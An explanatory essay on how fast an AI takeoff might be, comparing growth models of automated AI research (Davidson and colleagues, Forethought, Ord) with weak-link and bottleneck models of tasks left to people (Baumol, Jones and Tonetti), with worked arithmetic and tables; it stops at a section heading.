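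Computing capacity also seems to be growing faster. Davidson expected spending on chips to double every three years after the wake-up, and computing per dollar to double about every three years at first. At those rates, the amount of computing bought each year would double about every 18 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how governments could verify limits on AI development, assumes that installed capacity quadruples every year, which is three times as many doublings. If the largest training runs grew at that rate and algorithms became twice as efficient each year, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about four and a half years without any help from AI. Davidson's comparable figure was eight years. The shorter estimate depends on the assumed quadrupling continuing for the whole period.

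A newer estimate of takeoff is also shorter, but it covers a different range of AI capabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects 1.5 years at full speed between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. This period probably starts later than Davidson's, and it certainly ends later, because his ends when AI matches human professionals.

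Revenue can't show whether takeoff has started by Davidson's definition, because it measures the work customers already pay AI to do, while his starting point depends on what AI could do after a year of determined adaptation. His definition is therefore hard to use for noticing that a takeoff is under way, though it is good for building a model.

### Accounts that name a constraint

Some authors come close to defining takeoff speed by what holds AI back. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a physical measure. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work. The fast and slow views differ on whether physical production is a binding constraint on AI research. On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone for a few months,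 then produces centuries' worth of physical technology almost immediately. On the slow view, the feedback loop can't start until machines also do the physical work of producing AI, including making its chips, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, which holds that fundamental constraints limit the pace of AI progress no matter how much of the research AI does. In Christiano's slow takeoff, by contrast, progress still accelerates dramatically. According to *The Binding Constraint* (thesythesis.ai, 2026), the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that the bottleneck on growth will be people's capacity to verify what AI produces.

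None of these authors turns the idea into a general definition of slow and fast takeoff. Such a definition needs a way to tell which constraint binds, and development economists have worked on that problem for two decades.

### How to tell which constraint binds

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) aims to help poor countries choose among dozens of possible reforms. It assigns each obstacle a number equal to the direct gain from easing it slightly, which is zero if the obstacle doesn't bind, and recommends that governments start with the obstacle that has the largest number. The laboratory described earlier is short of deployment staff, so the capacity to deploy one more idea would add one deployed idea, while the capacity to test one more would add none.

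Economists rarely observe these numbers, so they infer them from indirect evidence. The simplest evidence is price, since a binding constraint is usually in short supply and therefore expensive, according to Harvard's Growth Lab. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, uses interest rates to explain low investment. If rates are high, the country lacks savings, and if they are low, it lacks projects worth investing in. He places Brazil in the first group and El Salvador in the second, where more savings would have helped little. The rental price of AI chips can similarly help explain why few firms use AI. If rents are rising, chips are probably in short supply. If rents are falling and chips stand idle, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of permission, trust or customers.

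Rodrik adds two tests. Activities that depend heavily on the scarce input should do worse than those that need little of it, and a constraint that hasn't changed can't explain a recent change in growth. These tests help because a high price alone can mislead. Electricity may be expensive only because fuel is, in which case another power station would add little. If an input has no market price, as with a regulator's approval, the shortage appears as a queue.

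### Constraints on research, deployment and growth

The table applies these tests to three stages: improving AI, putting it to use and expanding the wider economy. It combines arguments from several authors, none of whom proposed this classification.

| Stage | Scarce input | Takeoff is slower if | Takeoff is faster if | Sign that it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | only people can judge which ideas are good | AI runs whole projects | soaring pay for top researchers |
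| Research | Compute for experiments | ideas need testing at full scale | small tests predict large ones | researchers queue for chips |
| Research | Data | AI needs human examples or slow trials | AI can generate and check its own | extra compute helps little, extra data helps a lot |
| Deployment | Computing capacity | chip factories expand slowly | smaller models do the same work | usage limits, rising chip rents |
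| Deployment | Integration work | firms must redesign their processes | AI fits into existing jobs | high fees for installing the same model |
| Deployment | Permission | approval keeps its old pace | a large country approves quickly | growing queues of applications |
| Deployment | Trust | people must check every result | checking is cheap | backlogs of unchecked work |
| Growth | Machines | factories take years to build | machines build more machines | long order books, high returns on equipment |
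| Growth | Energy | power plants and grids expand slowly | new supply is quick to build | rising power prices, queues for grid connections |
| Growth | Land | few sites are suitable | remote sites work as well | rising rents for suitable sites |
| Growth | Human-only tasks | customers insist on people | customers accept machines | rising relative wages in those jobs |
| Growth | Buyers | income goes to people who don't spend it | new income pays for new goods or investment | falling prices, idle capacity |

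Most shortages raise the price of the scarce input, but a shortage of buyers lowers the price of everything else, so an observer looking only for high prices would miss it.

Specialists mention compute more than any other limit on research. It came up as a possible constraint in 11 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, while data came up in 5. One researcher at a leading company called human time "a very key constraint" at present, but expected it to disappear once models could evaluate their own work. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. How often a constraint came up doesn't show how important it is. The sample also wasn't random, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

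In one of those interviews, a former researcher at a leading company suggested that, very roughly, an extra $100,000 of compute used for AI research might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that return, a company should move chips from serving customers to research until the advantage disappears, and in 10 interviews researchers gave limited compute as a reason to keep models internal. Rising chip rents would show that compute is scarce, but not whether research or deployment is short of it.

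More compute may also bring less than proportional gains. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. In its calibration, better models make up for this by making research ten times faster with the same compute between the automation of coding and the point at which AI surpasses top experts. Whether this loop of better models and faster research keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research.

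Deployment can stall even as research speeds up. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen imagines AI producing good drug ideas at ten times the present rate. Until the regulator approves drugs faster, the rate of approval determines how many new ones reach patients. Cowen also mentions that workers who dislike AI can delay adoption by being slow to use it.

The same shortage can matter far more at one stage than at another. In what he called a wild guess, Davidson estimated that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold but speed up progress in computer hardware about a hundredfold. The shortage of equipment would thus hold back the production of houses and food much more than the design of chips.

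A limit on how far output can rise is also different from a limit on how fast it can rise. A sixfold rise is more than two doublings, so if output rose that much within two years, starting from ordinary growth, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even if a shortage of machines then stopped further growth. The shortage would make takeoff slow only if it began to limit growth early, while output was still close to its present level.

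## The case that automated research brings a fast takeoff

Chips, power and machinery are scarce partly because we don't know how to produce them more cheaply. People who expect automated research to bring a fast takeoff therefore treat research as the most important input. They argue that once AI systems can do research, better technology will ease the other shortages, and that easing each one will let more AI systems run.

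### A large supply of researchers

The careers charity 80,000 Hours introduces the argument in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. It says that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, and that if AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers, or about a hundred assistants for each human researcher.

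These assistants would improve the algorithms that determine how many of them the chips can run. For a given set of chips, that number has more than tripled each year. 80,000 Hours cites Davidson's 2025 estimate that automated research would most likely fit three years of progress into one year, and possibly ten years of progress. Three triplings would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million within a year, and doubling the chip supply would then raise that to 540 million. Few people now expect this to happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time.

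A count of researchers doesn't measure how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also thinks that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. But he sees them as something like a lower bound, since AI could work on its own intelligence as well as its efficiency, and the fastest route presumably includes both.

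### The technological loop and the economic loop

Davidson and colleagues put the argument into a growth model. The economy in their model produces goods and services and does research on AI software, computing hardware, and technology for everything else. AI labour, the amount of work AI can do, depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how much is spent on computing power.

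In the technological loop, progress in one kind of research speeds up another. Better software gets more AI labour out of the same chips, and some of that labour goes into designing better chips, which provide more AI labour for software research. Research in a field can therefore keep speeding up even as new ideas get harder to find, because progress in other fields keeps increasing its supply of AI labour.

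In the economic feedback loop, AI labour raises output, some of the extra output pays for more computing, and the computing supplies more AI labour. Today's economy has a weaker version, in which output pays for machines and machines raise output. That loop weakens over time because the number of workers doesn't rise with the number of machines. An economy that can buy AI labour avoids this limit for every task AI can do.

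Human history may contain an earlier example of accelerating growth. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from an Oxford research institute, reports that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land, and they found better ways to farm it. According to 80,000 Hours, growth has been steady over the last century because population stopped rising in line with output, and AI labour would restore that link.

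Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can also work inside a single company. A developer with a better model earns more and can rent more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But outside investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so for now the loop depends largely on expected revenue.

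### The condition for explosive growth

Growth in the model becomes explosive, in the sense that its rate keeps rising, when

*fY* + *fS* × *rS* + *fH* × *rH* + *fA* × *rA* / (1 − α) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *fY* | share of workers' tasks in producing goods and services that AI does | varies |
| *fS*, *fH*, *fA* | the same share in research on software, on hardware and on all other technology | varies |
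| *rS* | returns to software research | about 1 |
| *rH* | returns to hardware research | 5 |
| *rA* | returns to all other research | 0.32 |
| α | capital share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share | 0.4, so the labour share is 0.6 |

An example shows where the condition comes from. If AI does 10 percent of the tasks in every sector and AI labour rises by 1 percent, research effort in each field rises by 0.1 percent.

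- Software improves by 0.1 percent, because its returns are about one.
- Hardware improves by 0.5 percent.
- Other technology improves by 0.032 percent. This raises output by 0.053 percent, because a more productive economy also builds more machines. Dividing by the labour share accounts for them.
- AI's direct work on goods and services adds another 0.1 percent to output, and spending on computing rises in line with output.

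AI labour is the product of software efficiency, computing per dollar and dollars spent, so the percentage increases in these three add up to the percentage increase in AI labour. The original 1 percent increase leads to a further increase of about 0.75 percent, the next increase is smaller again, and the feedback fades. At 15 percent automation, a 1 percent increase leads to a further increase of 1.13 percent, and every round is bigger than the last.

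The result of this calculation depends mostly on the returns to hardware research, which are estimated from the history of Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2011, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. So each doubling of research effort brought nearly five doublings of computing power, even though each researcher was achieving a smaller percentage improvement than before.

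The value for other research, 0.32, is one divided by the economy-wide β of about 3 that Trammell and Korinek cite. The value for software is close to one if algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, though estimates vary widely.

### How little automation it takes

| Where AI does a share *f* of the tasks | Left side of the condition | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
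| Every sector | 7.53 × *f* | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 × *f* | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × *f* | 20% |
| Software research only | *f* | more than 100% if *rS* is exactly 1 |

In this model, automating a fifth of chip research thus has the same effect as automating all software research. A hardware research task counts five times as much as a goods-production task. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts this ratio at about ten, which doesn't follow from the values above.

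The threshold is sensitive to the hardware figure. Forethought assumes that thinking and design make up only about 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, and the rest is things like equipment. This would lower the returns to the part AI can supply from 5 to 3, and raise the threshold for automation everywhere from 13 to 18 percent.

Growth need not change much until automation is close to the threshold. At 4 percent automation everywhere, each gain in AI labour produces a further gain 30 percent as large, and all the rounds together add up to 1.4 times the original gain. At 8 percent automation the multiple is 2.5, and at 12 percent it is about 10. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8 percent automation is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. The economy would then be three-fifths of the way to the threshold, though an observer who saw growth double might think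 explosive growth was still far off.

The model assumes that AI does 13 percent of tasks as well as people do, and that more computing power always supplies more of this work. AI may therefore not have reached that level even if people already use chatbots for 13 percent of their tasks. If an employee still has to check each result, the task is at best partly automated.

### Forethought's odds for each loop

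Forethought reaches a similar conclusion with a less formal argument. It distinguishes three feedback loops and asks whether progress in each would accelerate once AI had fully automated the work. In the first, AI writes better software. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build the chips and the factories that make them.

| Loop | Returns to research | Odds of acceleration from this loop alone | Odds when combined with the loops above it |
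|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | about 80% | about 90% |

The estimate for chip technology starts at the historical value of 5. It falls to 3 because only part of the research consists of thinking, then doubles to 6 because more computing power also allows developers to train more capable models. It then drops to about 4 because the easy discoveries come first, and drops further because experts believe that current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

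Chip production gets the best odds because it needs no assumption about ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so returns are about one, and any improvement in robot technology raises them above one. Scarce minerals could lower returns, although innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past. This loop can only start once robots can do the physical work, so its high odds are little guide to how soon it would matter.

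The returns add up when loops run together, as in the condition above. If the loops were independent, there would be about an 82 percent chance that at least one of the first two would accelerate on its own, and about a 96 percent chance that at least one of the three would. Forethought's combined odds are lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. All of them would be weaker if greater intelligence did not help much with research.

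These odds leave out regulation and any deliberate decision to slow down, and Forethought presents them as a rough research note. They aren't independent evidence for the growth model, because Davidson, one of the model's authors, works at Forethought, and the note draws on mathematics that two of his co-authors, Halperin and Houlden, were then preparing.

### A singularity within six years

To estimate timing, Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. The left side of the condition is then 1.33. Within six years, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output.

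The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, assumes that human tasks never become a bottleneck, and uses investment rates that its authors call unrealistic. The result also depends heavily on software, which contributes 1 of the 1.33. If the returns to software research were below about 0.67, the same amount of automation would not produce an explosion.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate automation spread evenly over all sectors. The caption to their figure gives 16 years to the singularity at 15 percent automation and 9 years at 20 percent, but the text gives different dates, so neither number deserves much weight. If the caption is right, the singularity at 20 percent automation comes three years later than in the software case, even though the left side of the condition is higher, at 1.51. The likely reason is that software improves much faster than chips, factories or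 the rest of the economy, so a loop that runs mainly through software takes less time to complete. The condition determines whether growth explodes, but the timing depends on how fast each sector improves. An economy only just over the threshold might take many decades, as they acknowledge.

A singularity within six years would probably be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Suppose output grows 3 percent a year at first and follows a simple hyperbolic path, with its growth rate inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. If the singularity comes after six years, output grows by only about a third in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. If it comes after 16 years, output almost doubles in the equivalent four years, which puts the takeoff very close to the boundary between fast and slow. So the same feedback loops can produce either kind of takeoff,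 depending on how strong they are.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The simulation's equations assume that each improvement can be used immediately to make the next one. A reviewer had already criticised the same assumption in Davidson's 2023 model. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of improvement takes, and proves that there can be no singularity unless it falls rapidly towards zero.

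If each new generation of AI takes three months to build, only 24 generations fit into six years. Even if each were ten times better than the last, the total improvement would be enormous but finite. Infinitely many generations would fit only if they kept getting shorter, as doublings do in hyperbolic growth. But each generation requires training runs and tests, so at some point generations would stop getting shorter. Ord expects the period of accelerating growth to end around then.

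Even without a fixed generation time, growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity. Growth models usually assume that the rate of progress depends on a power of the technology's level, and under that assumption any accelerating path ends in a singularity. Ord gives an alternative in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability. Each tenfold gain in capability then adds the same amount to the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

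Adding many researchers at once also doesn't let them skip steps that have to happen in order. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual method of predicting an explosion from historical growth rates. Human research teams grew over years, so their record may be a poor guide to what happens when the number of researchers jumps within months.

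These objections weaken the case for the six-year date more than the case for very fast growth, because a fast takeoff does not require infinite output. Ten generations of AI, arriving three months apart and each several times better than the last, would be enough to transform research in two and a half years.

### How strong the research loop is now

AI already does part of AI research, so the strength of the feedback loop can partly be measured. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the returns to research are one, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which is about 15 percent per point.

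They then compared this threshold of 15 percent per point with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies from that time found no clear productivity gain from AI, but Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise about tenfold.

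The true figure for this period is probably below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a faster engineer speeds up only part of a research project. But an average over a year and a half obscures any recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, which would lower the threshold.

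A self-sustaining loop in AI research might not speed up the rest of the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful elsewhere. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid. AI might then make rapid progress in mathematics and software while improving slowly at messier work. This would be a limited kind of fast capability takeoff. The economic loop would be weak, because customers would have less reason to pay for the improvements.

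### Tasks that still need people

All the thresholds above assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. Davidson and colleagues concede that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they believe are important. With an elasticity below one, the remaining human tasks would increasingly hold back research and output as AI labour grew. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a growth model around this effect.

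Davidson and colleagues answer that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough relative to the growth of AI labour. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. AI does a share *f* of the tasks with labour equivalent to *N* researchers, and people do the rest. Research effort is then 1 / (*f*² / *N* + (1 − *f*)² / 100), which equals 100 without AI.

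| AI labour, in researchers | Research effort if people keep half the tasks | Research effort if the human share halves at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 320 | 492 |
| 1,600 | 376 | 1,575 |
| 6,400 | 394 | 5,669 |

If people keep half of the tasks, research effort can't exceed 400, and the loop dies out. If the human share instead halves with each fourfold increase in AI labour, from a half to a quarter, an eighth and then a sixteenth, the last increase still raises research effort 3.6-fold. At this elasticity, the human share has to keep halving at that rate to sustain the loop. On an explosive path, AI labour quadruples in less and less time, so automation has to keep speeding up too.

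Davidson and colleagues recognise that a task AI can never do would eventually end the explosion. How far the explosion goes first depends on how much of the work such tasks make up. If 5 percent of the laboratory's tasks stayed human forever, research effort could still rise to 400 times its original level. That would be more than enough for a fast takeoff if the other 95 percent became automatable quickly, but if they didn't, this high limit would make little difference to the first few years.

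The model's answer therefore depends on a rate of automation that nobody has measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this rate as a result of AI progress instead of a separate assumption. Better AI makes research cheaper and widens the range of research tasks that AI can do. Faster research would speed up automation, at least for tasks that people do only because AI isn't yet good enough. More capable AI would not take over tasks that people do for other reasons, such as signing a document when the law requires a person's signature.

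## The case that unautomated tasks hold growth back

Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly argue that tasks people keep for themselves, such as signing a document, would become a larger part of the economy, even if they may be a tiny part today. As AI made everything else cheaper, these tasks would take up a growing share of people's time and spending, and growth would depend increasingly on how fast that human work improved.

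### From Baumol's cost disease to weak links

Economists call William Baumol's 1960s version of this argument the cost disease. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who either make goods or care for the sick, and people always want one unit of care with each unit of goods. At first a worker can produce one unit of either. Then factory improvements let each worker make more goods, while a care worker still provides one unit of care.

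| Goods per factory worker | Workers in care | Units of goods, and of care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 67 |
| 10 | 91 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The first doubling of factory productivity raises output by a third. The next 500-fold improvement raises it by only half, because almost everyone already works in care. Carers' pay has to keep up with factory pay or nobody would do the job, so a unit of care eventually costs 1,000 times as much as a unit of goods, even though carers are as productive as before.

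Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 applied similar reasoning to single production processes. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If every step in a production process is necessary, trouble at any one of them can cut the output of the whole process. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones 2007) used this idea to help explain why income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest.

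Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this line of thought to AI in 2019. They suggested that AI might be the next phase of the automation that began with steam and electricity, which would let economists learn about it from history. They started from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which machines take over one task after another. In their version, bottlenecks could restrain growth, though growth could still explode if AI automated all production of both goods and ideas. But they held the productivity of machines and people at each task constant, and they took the pace of automation as given.

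### How tasks move from people to machines

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, let all of these change over time. In their model, production requires every task on a fixed list. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Tasks are much harder to substitute for one another. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, is below one, so even an infinite amount of one task can't replace another.

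Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and sorts 6 parcels, while a machine costs $60 an hour and sorts 10. The worker is cheaper, at $5 a parcel against $6. When a better machine can sort 12 parcels an hour for the same $60, the costs are equal and the firm switches. The switch saves nothing at first, but the firm gains later if machines improve faster than people. If the number of parcels sorted per hour rises by 4 percent a year for machines and half a percent for people, and hourly costs stay the same, then after 20 years the machine sorts a parcel for $2.28, while a worker would cost $4.53.

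Jones and Tonetti can therefore say that none of growth comes from automation, if automation means only the moment a task switches from people to machines. They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Very little does if Apple counts as new only in its first year, but nearly all of it does if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

Better machines make automated tasks cheaper. Since the economy can't do much more with those tasks alone, spending on them falls, which lowers the share of income that goes to capital. Automating more tasks increases spending on machines and raises that share again. These two effects have roughly offset each other for most of the period since 1950. Capital's share of income in US private business was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023.

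### The gain from infinite productivity in part of the economy

The model gives a simple formula for an extreme case. Sort all tasks into two groups, and suppose that machines become infinitely productive at the first group and nothing changes in the second. Output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ that the two groups produce:

*Y*^((σ−1)/σ) = *a*₁ × *Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *a*₂ × *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ)

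The constants *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how important each group is. In a competitive economy, each group's share of total spending equals its term on the right divided by the left side. If the first group's share is *s*, the second term is therefore (1 − *s*) times the left side.

Because σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As *Y*₁ goes to infinity, the first term shrinks to zero and only the second remains. So the left side falls to 1 − *s* times its old value, and undoing the exponent gives

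new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, at half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP.

| σ | Exponent | Gain from infinite software (*s* = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (*s* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.9% | 19% |
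| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6.2% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value of σ, and print 18 percent where the arithmetic gives 19. Conversable Economist also reports a 19 percent gain, citing Jones's 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, but for cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that gain when σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to the model. When σ is 0.3, infinite productivity in half the economy would raise output by 35 percent.

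The gain depends heavily on σ. At a σ of 0.3, it equals nine years of growth at 2 percent a year, while at 0.75 it equals about six decades of growth at that rate. At a σ of one or more, the gain is infinite even for software.

### Estimates of σ

Nobody has measured σ across tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti use estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper limit on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms put more of them into tasks they have already automated, and they also automate new tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, while σ includes only the first.

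They cite a 2022 review of many earlier estimates, by Gechert and colleagues, that arrives at an average of 0.3. Two other papers they cite give higher figures, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. A σ of 0.3 fits all of these estimates if the second response is fairly strong, but a σ of 0.75 fits none of them.

Computers provide a separate check on σ. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If σ were one or higher, so much cheap computing should have kept steady or raised the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of private-business income during the dot-com boom, and has since fallen to about 3 percent. This is good evidence that σ was below one for computing, but it can't establish the exact value, because computers were also taking over new tasks. The data come from a 2024 release, so they exclude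 much of the recent spending on AI chips.

### The cost of freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti apply the model to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after accounting for additional workers and machines. They split its growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × machine advantage

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. In US private business since 1950, productivity has grown by 1.2 percent a year, the baseline was about −0.1 percent, the capital share averaged 35 percent and the machine advantage was at least 3.6 points. A baseline near zero is plausible because the official statistics have already removed the effect of more schooling. As Jones and Tonetti point out,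 a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than one in 1950.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task. The automated tasks would have become extremely cheap, the capital share would have fallen almost to zero, and the machine advantage would have applied to hardly any of the economy. At least 87 percent of later productivity growth in private business would not have happened.

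The shares are smaller for individual industries, partly because a freeze in 1987 has had less time to affect growth. Freezing automation that year would have removed 57 percent of productivity growth in motor vehicles, half in retail and in software, and 20 percent in computers.

For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which no statistical agency tracks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for an industry, all of which people could do and had done in 1950, and to estimate how far firms had automated each task in each period. They then took a simple average of these estimates. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in an average year.

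This is the weakest part of the evidence. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on the machine advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. The result also depends on σ. At 0.1 the freeze removes 57 percent of productivity growth, and at 0.5 it removes 134 percent, which means that productivity would have fallen. In an earlier draft, released in January 2026, Jones and Tonetti found that the freeze removed essentially all of the growth, and they warned that using ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in the results. The general idea that growth came from automating more and more tasks is much safer than the 87 percent figure.

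The 81 percent also can't be compared with the thresholds in the previous section, where AI doing 13 percent of tasks could set off an explosion. Jones and Tonetti count everything people did in 1950, including work machines took over decades ago, while the 13 percent refers to tasks workers do now.

### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on producing ideas, which make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Ideas get harder to find at the economy-wide rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated, a β of 3.

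They run this model with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the historical trend in private business, where machines have an advantage of 3.6 points a year. In the second, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the advantage is 9.5 points a year.

| | AI continues private-business trends | AI makes the whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
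| Growth of income per person | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | above 6 percent by 2030, near 10 percent by 2040 |
| Outcome | income 13 percent above the old trend in 2060 | infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks stay human |

These figures come from the March 2026 draft and are still changing. In the January draft's main simulation, incomes were 19 percent above trend by 2060. In slides for a May talk, Jones showed a gain of about 15 percent in the private-business case and growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the computer case. The private-business case shows the same slow acceleration in every version, while the date and speed of the acceleration in the computer case depend much more on details of the calibration.

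The computer case also starts from a counterfactual, with growth of 4.2 percent a year in 2020, about twice the actual rate. If growth made that jump only now, each milestone would come some years later.

Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks left to people. Machines may eventually do every task, they may never do 3 percent of tasks, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. In the private-business case, these assumptions lead to very different growth in the long run. Growth explodes if machines can do everything, but falls back to half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve, if 3 percent of tasks stay human. Yet the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so a forecast for this century barely depends on whether machines can eventually do every task.

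A single number summarises the difference between the two cases. It measures how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce each other, and growth explodes if it is above one. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

(improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7 / 0.7) / 3, or about one. The exact value in their calibration is 0.95, so growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year and never explodes. For the computer industry the value is about 2.

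In the same approximation, increasing σ to 0.5 raises the private-business number to 1.3, and growth eventually explodes. But a rough timing formula from the same paper puts that explosion more than 150 years away. So if automation keeps to its historical pace, a higher σ changes the distant future much more than the next few decades.

Even the computer case would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. In the simplified equation that Jones and Tonetti use to explain the timing of that case, income almost triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins.

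The dangers of AI could arrive quickly even if unautomated tasks hold growth back. Jones argues that weak links may bring these dangers forward, because damage to one link can disable a whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Whether AI changes the parameters

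Jones and Tonetti estimate σ and their model's other parameters from data on machines that each did a narrow range of tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that estimates based on the last 40 years or more will still hold with AI. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which new ideas get harder to find, and might help them direct their efforts better. Jones and Tonetti's model also has only one stock of ideas for the whole economy, so it can't represent AI research speeding itself up while other fields lag behind, which is the main mechanism in the case for a fast takeoff.

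Davidson and colleagues separate software, hardware and other research but assume a σ of one, while Jones and Tonetti use a low σ but treat all research as one category. Each model omits a feature that is decisive in the other, so we can learn little from comparing their dates about which omission matters more.

The objection is weaker against σ itself. σ describes how easily one task can substitute for another, and a house needs both a design and wiring whether a person or a machine does the designing. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number would grow with investment instead of with the human population. But the model already treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task, so a digital worker that can do a task is equivalent to a very good machine for it. Adding such workers speeds up automation but does not change σ.

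σ could still be higher in the long run than in the data. If cognitive work became almost free, people might find uses for it that nobody has considered at today's prices, and buy less of what remained scarce. That would raise the gains in the formula. To remove the limit altogether, though, σ would have to reach one, well above the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite.

### Automation faster than any past trend

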